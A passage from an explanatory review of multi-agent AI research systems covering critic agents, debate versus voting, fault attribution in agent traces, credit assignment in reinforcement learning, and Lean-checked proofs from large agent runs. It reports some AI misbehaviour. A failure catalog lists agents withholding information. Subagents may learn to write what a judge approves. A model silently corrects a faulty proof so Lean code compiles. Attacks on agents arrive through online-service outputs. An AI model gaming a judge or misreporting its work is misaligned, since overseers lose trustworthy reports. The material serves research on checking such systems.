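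The literature can also mislead the author and reviewer agents. Gottweis and colleagues note that their system relies on open-access papers, has access to few negative results and may repeat published errors.

Evidence from outside the system is encouraging but limited. Experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 research goals, and Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, slightly better than the four-system average of 2.5. In a search for leukemia drugs, specialists chose five of the top 30 candidates for laboratory testing, and three inhibited cancer cells. One of three drugs from a later list, which had no earlier evidence for this use, also inhibited them. These tests covered highly ranked candidates, so they do not show whether lower-ranked ones would have done worse.

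### The Team of Rivals

Critics can also have the power to block work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, a financial-analysis product from Isotopes AI with over 50 specialized agents. A planner first writes down what an acceptable result must contain, and the user approves the plan. Other agents write code, which runs separately from the language models. Critics then judge the results against the planner's criteria. The critics run on models from different companies than the agents they check.

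If a critic rejects the work, the team tries again without changing the plan. After repeated rejections, the problem goes back to the user. In one case, agents had to match nine invoices with a company's recorded expenses. A critic noticed that the extracted data had no invoice numbers for the healthcare bills, and fixing this took four attempts. Without the critic, the table would have had the right columns but some blank cells, and the later steps would have run without an error message.

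The company examined 522 sessions with real users:

| Stage | Sessions that reached it | Sessions resolved there |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 522 | 130 (24.9%) |
| Code and chart critics | 392 | 344 (87.8%) |
| Critic of the final output | 48 | 7 (14.6%) |

Users rejected the remaining 41 results, or 7.9%. The last critic resolved far fewer of its cases than the first two, probably because the easier errors were already gone. Many of the remaining problems came from unclear requests or personal preferences, which a critic cannot resolve from the output.

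Vijayaraghavan and colleagues multiply the failure rates of the stages, $0.75 \times 0.122 \times 0.854$, and get 0.078, which matches the share of results that users rejected. The match is automatic, because all the rates come from the same counts:

$$\frac{392}{522} \times \frac{48}{392} \times \frac{41}{48} = \frac{41}{522}$$

It therefore says nothing about whether the critics make independent mistakes.

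The catch rates are probably too high. If a user did not notice an error, the session counted as a success. The company also did not measure false alarms, so a critic that rejected good work and accepted the next attempt got credit for a catch. If 100 of the 344 catches were false alarms, the first critics' real catch rate would be 244 out of 292, or 84%.

In the 392 sessions that needed more than one attempt, the extra attempts used 38.6% of the credits charged to customers and 21.8% of the processing time. The 109 sessions with six or more extra attempts accounted for 68% of the credits used by extra attempts. These figures count only the extra attempts, so they leave out the critics' first reviews.

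On one reconciliation task with a known answer, the team was right in 18 of 20 trials and a single agent in 6 of 10. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. The team also took two to four times as long.

### Whether debate beats a vote

Agents in a debate criticize each other's answers, so debate seems a better check than a vote on their first answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested this on 23 small models by comparing debate with a majority vote over nine independent answers, using the same amount of computation for both methods.

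Debate scored 3.3 percentage points higher than a single answer on school mathematics, 6.6 higher on general knowledge and 5.7 higher on common-sense questions. It did not beat the vote on any of them, and it scored 2.3 points lower than the vote on common-sense questions.

Other results are similar. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because many of its wins and losses canceled out. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that revised their answers on their own did at least as well as debating copies of the same model. On a set of hard general-knowledge questions, this held for all three models tested.

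More elaborate forms of debate sometimes do better. *HCP-MAD* (2026) had different models debate and then gave some votes extra weight. It scored 54.04% on GPQA, compared with 52.53% for a simple majority. Those percentages are consistent with a 198-question test, on which the difference would be three answers. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) passed on only messages selected to keep the debate diverse. It beat a majority vote in eight of twelve comparisons and lost the other four.

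These tests used questions with short, known answers, so they provide little evidence about research in which each agent has different documents. Debate in that setting could introduce new evidence, but it could also create the pressure to conform described earlier.

The lead agent probably needs to arrange a discussion only if the independent answers conflict. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, most corrections came in the first exchange, so one round may be enough. Teams that mixed models also did better, overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model.

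### How a checker can make matters worse

An approval can give a false claim more authority. In Dong's experiment, the tracing software passed all 25 reports in which a wrong number appeared consistently. Each report had a complete and accurate trail back to the log, but the number there was false. The experiment shows that false results can be approved, but it did not measure how much more a reader or a lead agent trusts them afterward. To limit this risk, a checker should state exactly what it checked, such as "the figure matches the cited page", instead of marking the claim "verified".

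An agent can also abandon a correct answer when challenged. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues asked a single agent to verify its work in five trials where it had found the right answer, and in three it switched to a wrong one. These trials do not show the overall effect of asking, because every answer was already correct and verification could not improve it.

Larger tests suggest that reconsidering helps on average, though some good answers are lost. In *The Cost of Consensus*, revision substantially improved on the models' first answers, and in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate corrected more answers than it spoiled.

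In the 100-claim example, the checker challenges seven false claims and nine true ones. If the original agents correct four of the seven false claims but replace five of the nine true ones with false ones, the number of false claims rises from 10 to 11. An agent should therefore change a challenged claim only if it has new evidence or can identify the mistake, and the system should keep the original version.

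The third danger is that the other agents become less careful because they expect the checker to find their mistakes. This is plausible, but there is very little evidence that it happens to AI agents. In the closest example from Dong's project, many late review rounds found faults in repairs written to satisfy the previous round. This shows that revisions need their own check, but not that anyone had taken less care.

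One episode in the 936-agent experiment suggests that checking can instead make agents more careful. Less than two minutes after the journal's editor warned about faulty code, another agent audited its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% without the leak, and the agent withdrew the paper. To test whether expecting a check makes subagents careless, a builder can give them the same briefs with and without a sentence about a later check, then compare the errors in their unchecked reports.

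### Testing a checker with planted errors

Verification failures are common enough to have their own category in MAST, a catalog of how multi-agent systems fail. A builder can find many of them in advance by giving the checker work with known errors:

1. Collect reports that a person has verified against their sources, and make a faulty copy of each.
2. Plant different kinds of error. One copy might have a wrong digit in the report alone, and another the same wrong digit everywhere. Others could lose a caveat, use a figure from the wrong year, leave out an important finding or rely on a false statement in the brief.
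3. Mix the clean and faulty versions, and give each to the checker in a fresh context, without saying that the test includes planted errors.
4. Count a catch only if the checker identifies the planted error. In one of Dong's tests, a single reading raised objections to 9 of 110 faulty programs but described the actual failure in only five to seven.
5. Read every objection to a clean version, since some may be correct.
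6. Include corrected versions that openly state a limitation, to find out whether the checker punishes honesty as the journal's referees did.

The test needs a fair number of errors. If a checker catches 14 of 20 errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If it catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 78%.

Even a large test can overstate how well the checker works, because planted errors tend to be easier to find than natural ones. Dong's auditor blocked 90 of 92 programs with planted faults, but only 33 of 110 with natural ones. The two sets involved different programming problems, which may explain part of the gap. Dong also cites a study of real errors in scientific manuscripts in which no model found more than 21.1% of them. The test should therefore include mistakes that went undetected in earlier runs.

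Testing two checkers on the same set of known errors can show whether the second is worth its cost. If each misses 30 of 100 errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about nine. If both miss the same 28, the second checker catches only two more errors, and the money would be better spent on a different kind of check, such as a fresh search.

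## Finding which agent was at fault and training on the answer

Builders know where an error is when they planted it, but when a real run ends in a wrong answer, they have to work out which agent caused it, and at which step, before deciding what to fix. Training also requires working out which agents were responsible, so that the right ones are rewarded for a good answer or penalized for a bad one.

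Where an error appears is often a poor guide to its cause. In the Halvek example, the false sentence about waiting times is in the lead agent's answer, but the mistake began with a subagent that was researching something else. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) summarizes a programming experiment in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures.

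Counting each agent's mistakes doesn't show which agent was at fault. A subagent's false report does no harm if the lead agent notices the error and discards the report. Another subagent may find the right answer, but the lead agent may ignore it.

### A catalog of failures

The best-known attempt to sort these failures is MAST, which researchers at UC Berkeley published in 2025. They studied 150 traces from multi-agent systems and derived 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

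| Group | Some of the failures in it |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys its instructions, repeats steps or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent doesn't ask about an unclear request, drifts from its task, withholds information or ignores what another agent told it |
| Verification | The team stops too early, or a check approves a wrong result |

The annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

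$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. The researchers then used an AI judge to label a larger collection of over 1,600 traces.

The agents in those traces ran on models such as GPT-4o, so the frequencies are out of date. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to three newer models. Incorrect verification was the failure that best separated failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. These gaps are partly built into the label, since any check that approved the final answer of a failed run was by definition incorrect, and they don't show that better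 checking would have made the failed runs succeed.

Some of MAST's categories also fit current research systems poorly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined teams whose agents each have a private context. Its list of failures has no counterpart to MAST's categories for lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps, because those apply to agents that share one process. It does include ignoring another agent's input, which it calls "delegation without integration". Li and colleagues' newer classification of coding failures, with a kappa of 0.77, covers problems that MAST's older systems could hardly have had, such as waiting too long for a large batch of subagents.

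A count of failures can also reflect the test more than the agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of attacks on AI agents in which 84.9% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through the output of an online service. However, 84.6% of all the tasks they could classify used that route. After adjusting for the type of attack and the unsafe behavior it aimed at, they found no clear difference between the routes.

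### Naming the agent and the step

A builder usually needs more than a category. Most benchmarks of fault attribution ask for the agent and the step responsible, and they define the responsible step by what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) gives the usual definition, which in simplified form is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tilde\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

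where $\tilde\tau^{(t)}$ is the run as it would have continued after a correction at step $t$, and $Z$ is 1 for failure and 0 for success. Any step whose correction would have saved the run is a decisive error, and the blame goes to the earliest one.

Other benchmarks define the step at fault differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) picks the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the Halvek run, the first subagent's report is at fault under the usual definition, because correcting it would have saved the answer. But the lead agent could still have opened the news item at that point, so failure was not yet inevitable, and the second definition picks a much later step, possibly the final answer itself. *ASCon* (2026) avoids choosing by allowing several faulty agents and steps in one run.

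In the first benchmark of this kind, Who&When (2025), people labeled the agent and step at fault in failed runs, and language models then tried to identify the same agent and step. The models used one of three methods: reading the whole trace at once, reading it one step at a time until they found the error, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models of the time found the right step in under 10% of cases.

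Part of that poor result came from the instructions. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the rules that the human annotators had followed, GPT-4o's step accuracy rose from 6% to 24% on one part of the benchmark. The model also received the correct answer to the original task, which a builder investigating a real failure may not have.

The labels were another problem. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases and judged 14 of them uncertain. On the other 15, GPT-5 found the labeled step 53% of the time, compared with 7% on the uncertain ones. In nine of the uncertain cases, the agents had tried several plans in one run, each with its own mistakes. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step. (A case could have more than one problem.)

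In five cases, two agents shared the fault. In one of these, a lead agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. A label that names only one agent leaves out the other's mistake.

Newer methods do much better, though they still fail to find the faulty step about half the time. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* first has a model work out which steps depend on which. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) narrows the trace to a set of candidate steps before a model judges them, which raised GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 percentage points. The best method in that paper's tests named the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 50.0%.

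Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. In a run with five agents and 60 steps, a random guess has a 20% chance of naming the right agent and less than a 2% chance of naming the right step. A step accuracy of 50% is far better than guessing, but a builder who changes a system based on one such diagnosis will still change the wrong thing about half the time.

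*Who&When Pro*, a larger 2026 benchmark, avoids disputed labels by creating the failures. Its software exactly replays the start of a successful run, inserts one error and lets the agents continue, so the cause of each failure is known. The collection has 12,326 failed runs on tasks from 26 existing benchmarks. However, a method's success at finding planted errors may overstate how well it finds natural ones.

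Runs whose cause of failure is known can also be used as training data. *AgenTracer*, presented at ICLR 2026, trained a small model to diagnose failures using replays and inserted faults. The model beat much larger general-purpose models by up to 18.18% on Who&When.

### Following one false sentence to its source

This diagnosis works backward through the Halvek run. A reader has complained that the factory isn't making chips yet, so the builder starts from the sentence that is true only if it is, and compares each statement with the text received by the agent that wrote it.

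| Statement | Written by | What the author had received |
|---|---|---|
| New supply has cut waiting times by six weeks | Lead agent | A report crediting the factory, and a page with the correct figures but no cause |
| The factory explains the shorter waits | Second subagent | Search results that never mention the factory, and a brief stating that it was making chips |
| The factory has been making chips since March | Lead agent, in the brief | A report that the factory opened in March |
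| The factory opened in March 2025 | First subagent | A news item describing an opening ceremony |

The search tool worked, and the figures were right. The first subagent described a ceremony as an opening, and the lead agent then described the opening as the start of production. If the news item itself had reported that production had begun, the source would be at fault, and the builder would need to look at how the subagent chose it.

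To find out whether the first subagent's report caused the false conclusion, the builder restores the run to the moment before the lead agent received the report. The builder changes one sentence of the report to mention a ceremony and say that the source does not give a production date. Everything else stays the same, and the agents continue.

One rerun is not enough, because agents vary from run to run and might have avoided the mistake anyway. The builder also needs reruns with nothing changed. Suppose ten reruns of each kind give these results:

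| Change | Reruns with the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 |
| Report corrected | 1 of 10 |
| Report left alone, but the brief asks the second subagent to check whether production has started | 2 of 10 |

The report clearly affected the conclusion. If the unchanged reruns had produced the false conclusion only four times in ten, a single good rerun after the correction would have been weak evidence of this, because a rerun would have had a 60% chance of being good even without the correction.

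The last row shows that a better brief would also have prevented the failure. Under the usual rule, the first subagent gets the blame because its mistake came earlier. But changing the brief is probably a better way to prevent the next failure. Requiring lead agents to mark unchecked claims in their briefs would help with mistakes from any subagent, while correcting this report fixes only this run.

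### How far to trust a rerun

Many methods of fault attribution don't rerun the system. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, an AI judge reads the trace and estimates which correction would have changed the outcome. This takes much less computation, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a trace cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that happened in the same run. They want anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure to support the claim with a rerun, or with a method that its developers have checked against reruns.

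Ma and colleagues' DoVer automates this. It splits a failed run into separate attempts, has a model suggest what went wrong in each, edits the lead agent's plan or instructions at that point, and lets the system continue. The edits repaired 18% of failed runs on one set of web tasks and 28% on another. On mathematics problems in a different agent framework, they repaired 49%.

On the web tasks, the reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suggested causes and left the rest undecided. A failed repair counts against a suggestion only if the agents carried out the edited instruction. DoVer edits only what the lead agent writes, so it can't fix a subagent that lacks a necessary tool.

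A restored run may differ from the original in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed procedure in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

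The saved states did not include the software's position in a sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers also restored that, all 24 matched. The final grade was the same in every case, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the problem. A builder should therefore compare at least one restored, unedited run with the original, step by step.

For web research, the rerun should use the pages saved in the trace wherever possible, because the live pages may have changed. The builder also has to correct every stored copy of the false claim. If the first subagent saved the opening date to a shared memory, correcting only its report would leave the false date in memory, where the next agent could find it.

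### One reward for a whole team

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. With one agent, this works even if nobody knows which choices mattered, because good choices turn up more often in successful attempts. With a team, the reward is a much noisier measure of how well each agent did. If eight subagents contribute to one answer and all receive the same reward, a subagent that wrote a false report is rewarded whenever the others make up for it.

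*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on an openly released model, describes a way around this problem. Its developers trained only the lead agent. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treated their reports as it would treat search results, as information that the lead agent receives but isn't responsible for. The developers gave uncertain credit and unstable training as the reasons for this choice. The lead agent's reward was

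$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term rewards the quality of the final answer. The first rewards starting subagents, because lead agents otherwise tended to settle into doing everything themselves. That reward alone could teach them to start many pointless subagents, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of subtasks that subagents complete. The developers gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that by the end only the quality of the final answer was rewarded.

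On tasks that require collecting many items, the resulting team achieved an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of training the lead agent from the effect of having subagents. The method can teach a lead agent to give clearer briefs and to distrust certain reports, but it doesn't teach the subagents to write better reports.

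### How LEAD-RL assigns credit

LEAD-RL, a method from Wu and colleagues, trains the lead agent and subagents together but doesn't always give them the same credit. An AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, labels each subagent report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, and the subagent's brief, report and tool results, but not the lead agent's final answer or whether that answer was right.

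A helpful report gives accurate, supported information that brings the team closer to the answer. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the question described an unnamed cricket match from the 1980s and asked how many extras (runs not credited to a batter) it had. The lead agent assigned five candidate matches to five subagents. A well-supported report that rules out one of these matches can count as helpful even though it doesn't contain the answer.

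A harmful report makes a confident claim that would seriously mislead the team. A report that is neither helpful nor harmful is neutral, such as one that duplicates work, honestly describes a failed search, or makes a correct guess without evidence. If the judge's confidence in a helpful or harmful label is below 0.8, the label becomes neutral.

The team's reward depends only on the final answer. For each question, the system makes four complete runs and calculates how much better or worse each did than the average:

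$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

$R_j$ is 1 if run $j$ got the right answer and 0 if it did not, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive $A$ makes the agents' behavior in that run more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The lead agent always receives $A$. A subagent receives $g(c, A)$, which depends on the label $c$ of its report:

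$$g(c,A) = \begin{cases} \max(A,0) & \text{helpful} \\ A & \text{neutral} \\ \min(A,0) & \text{harmful} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two of the four runs succeed. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so $A$ is +1 for the successful runs and −1 for the failed ones.

| Report | Shared credit, run succeeds | Shared credit, run fails | LEAD-RL, run succeeds | LEAD-RL, run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
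| Helpful | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If a report doesn't affect whether the run succeeds, shared credit averages zero over the four runs, and the subagent learns nothing from it. With the gate, a helpful report averages +0.5 and a harmful one −0.5. A subagent that honestly reports finding nothing still shares the team's penalty when the run fails, but over many runs it does better than one that confidently reports something false.

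Another step keeps large teams from dominating the training. The system divides each subagent's credit by the number of subagents in the run with nonzero credit, then multiplies it by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training. In a failed run with two helpful reports, one neutral report and one harmful report, the subagents that wrote the helpful reports get zero. Early in training, the other two each get 0.4 × (−1) / 2, or −0.2.

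### What the selective credit achieved

Wu and colleagues compared LEAD-RL with two other forms of reinforcement learning on BrowseComp. All three started from the same version of Ling-3-Flash, which had already learned to delegate by imitating example runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Tool calls on the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
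| Lead agent only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Both, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Both, LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Shared credit lowered accuracy and made reports worse, as one would expect if it rewarded bad reports and penalized good ones. LEAD-RL improved both accuracy and report quality. It also shortened the critical path by 24.5% compared with shared credit, although the reward did not include speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports reduced the lead agent's need for follow-up searches, but they did not measure this directly.

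The accuracy gain is less certain than the shorter critical path. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the 2.49-point gain over shared credit has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the two results are treated as separate samples. LEAD-RL gained only one point over the starting version. Most of Ling's improvement came before reinforcement learning, when imitation added 14.5 points to the untrained model's score of 58.0% with subagents.

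Training only the lead agent gave the lowest accuracy, but this is not a fair test of Kimi K2.5's method because it used a different model and lacked Kimi's extra rewards for delegation. Wu and colleagues also point out a mismatch that can arise when the lead agent and subagents share one model. If the subagents stay fixed during training but the updated model plays both roles afterward, the lead agent ends up working with different subagents from the ones it trained with.

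### A judge that knows the answer

LEAD-RL depends on the judge's labels being right. If the judge labels a harmful report as helpful, the agent that wrote it keeps the reward when the team succeeds and avoids the penalty when the team fails, which is worse than shared credit. The 0.8 confidence threshold reduces this risk, but the judge's confidence is uncalibrated. The judge also receives at most 8,000 characters of tool output, so the passage that supports a claim may be missing.

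The rates of harmful reports also come from an AI judge's assessments, and the subagents had trained on such assessments, so part of the fall may be due to subagents learning to write what the judge approves of.

The judge estimates how useful a report could be but doesn't measure its effect on the answer. To measure that, the trainers would have to remove or correct the report and rerun the rest of the search, as in the Halvek diagnosis. Each round of LEAD-RL's training uses about 128 complete runs with up to 16 subagents each. Testing every report once could therefore take up to 2,048 partial reruns per round, and one rerun per report would often give a misleading result.

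Trainers would need a known answer even with unlimited reruns, because they have to tell which reruns succeeded. After training, the agents don't need the judge or the correct answer, so they can work on open research questions. But they will have learned to write reports on questions with short, checkable answers, where a false claim usually leads away from the one known answer. When a question has no agreed answer, a judge has much less evidence for deciding whether a report was misleading.

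## Judging the output of a very large run

A judge that has the right answer can grade thousands of reports, but an open research question has no known answer, so people have to decide what to believe. In the largest runs of 2026, the agents wrote far more than anyone could read. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words, while working on one problem in fluid mechanics. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need over 3,000 years to read them all.

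Most of that text records failed attempts, so nobody needs to read all of it. How much people need to read depends on how a run turns its work into claims and what has already checked those claims. Four runs from 2026 differ widely in both.

| Run | Division of the work | Checks | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta function (Anthropic, August) | About 60 subagents, each with its own brief | Referee agents, then a Lean proof | Understanding the argument, its novelty and its importance |
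| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September) | Groups working on different versions of the problem, with about 10,000 agents in the successful group | A Lean proof | Whether the formal statement and the written paper are right, and who deserves credit |
| Purdue University (September) | Groups of agents, each given a topic or a whole field | A fresh agent for each result, plus proof or computation where possible | Months of review for correctness, novelty and usefulness |
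| CRISPR-like enzymes (Anthropic, September) | About 950 agents searching DNA databases | Nothing comparable to a formal proof | What the enzymes do, and whether the finding was new |

### Sixty subagents and a 26-page draft

The Riemann zeta function describes how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in August, says that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line. Anthropic reports that an employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. It proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros are on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

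Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, a longer history that Claude compiled from the logs, sorts the 60 subagents by what they contributed. Two supplied the core ideas. Thirty made attempts that failed or went unused, including two that the user's interruption cancelled before they ran. Thirteen checked other agents' work, and the remaining 15 produced side results, supporting material, a literature review and the paper.

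The lead agent usually read only a subagent's final message. It sent any claimed theorem to referees, with instructions to find the error and not to read each other's reports. When one subagent claimed that at least half the zeros were on the line, the lead agent told the user that its "prior is that it's wrong" and gave each of three referees one part of the argument. All three accepted their part, but one found a gap caused by a false premise and proposed a repair. Nearly every research brief also required testing the argument on a similar mathematical object for which the hypothesis is known to fail, because an argument that works equally well there must contain a mistake.

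One referee's confidence was 0.99 or higher in the central lemma behind the two-thirds result, but only about 0.4 in the whole theorem, because the theorem also relied on earlier work that this referee had not examined. Another gave 0.93, assuming the earlier work was right. A summary that quoted only 0.99 and 0.93 would have hidden the main doubt, which was about the earlier work.

The lead agent also misattributed some of the work. It credited the repair to a fourth referee, who had made it rigorous but had not come up with it, and the error carried over into the paper draft. The logs showed where the repair came from.

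After the final 26-page draft, the lead agent wrote, "The next reader should be a person." Two of Anthropic's mathematicians validated the paper, two outside experts examined it, and Claude and another Anthropic employee produced the Lean proof. The human readers could concentrate on one argument instead of the 31 million tokens the agents had written.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that the flow stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Agents could communicate only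 within their group.

Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. About 88 hours after the start, the agents found a proof that the flow can break down. Putting the proof into Lean took another 17 hours. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

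Once the groups had shared ideas, their agreement was no longer independent evidence. This mattered little for correctness, because the result depended on the Lean check rather than a vote. Only one group had to succeed, as in a search for a single obscure fact, provided the system could recognize a correct proof.

When a run produces many candidate results and few are right, the main difficulty is identifying the right ones. Suppose agents produce 10,000 candidates, of which 10 are correct. A checker that accepts every correct result and rejects 95% of the wrong ones still accepts about 500 wrong ones, so only 2% of what it accepts is correct. If the candidates are formal proofs, a checker that accepts every valid proof and no invalid ones leaves just the 10. Very large teams are therefore particularly well suited to problems with formal proofs. On other problems, adding agents can make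 a good result harder to find among bad ones that look just as convincing.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on how many agents worked on it or how confused their messages were. But Lean only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A careless Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it. Other mistakes are more dangerous because they make a statement easier to prove.

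When Lu and colleagues' agents formalized a theorem about quantum states, they added an assumption that most of the relevant objects do not satisfy. The proof was valid, so Lean accepted it, but the theorem covered far fewer cases than the researchers intended. Many later steps relied on the same assumption, so correcting it meant reorganizing much of the work. The researchers found problems like this by reviewing a readable 150-page outline six times. The complete library had about 227,000 lines of code.

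Buzzard recommends asking four questions about Lean code written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, without changed definitions or hidden assumptions?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean itself?

Software can answer the last three questions, though compiling may need a large computer. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first question can be quick or very slow to answer. Parallel agents took eleven days to produce the Fermat proof, but Anthropic reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to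 have checked all the difficult definitions.

Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't contain its main theorem. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, by Buzzard's count on Xena. In about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only "comes with a Lean proof" could easily have assumed it.

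A valid formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, so the code compiled and confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

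Bastounis and colleagues found another kind of mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one estimate, the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. The theorem still holds, but a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's intermediate results can't rely on the Lean check for it.

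Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem answers the question people cared about. OpenAI proved official versions of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that most people mean the version without such a force. The Clay Mathematics Institute said in September that the problem had apparently been settled. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

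A result's importance can also change quickly. Anthropic did not expect the methods behind its 67.2% result to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later, a proof of the hypothesis showed that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, which made the percentage obsolete.

### The Riemann proof

Alpöge released that proof, made with Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains that two programs confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Having the statement in a trusted library made the first of Buzzard's questions much easier to answer.

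Much less is public about how the agents worked. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge describes starting from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. The work took months of expert guidance. Anthropic does not appear to have published a log like the one for the zeta result, so there is no good basis for comparing how the two projects divided their work.

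Mathematicians still have to find out why the proof works. No human has read all the code, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". An explanation could supply ideas for other problems, which a certificate alone can't do.

### Research without a formal check

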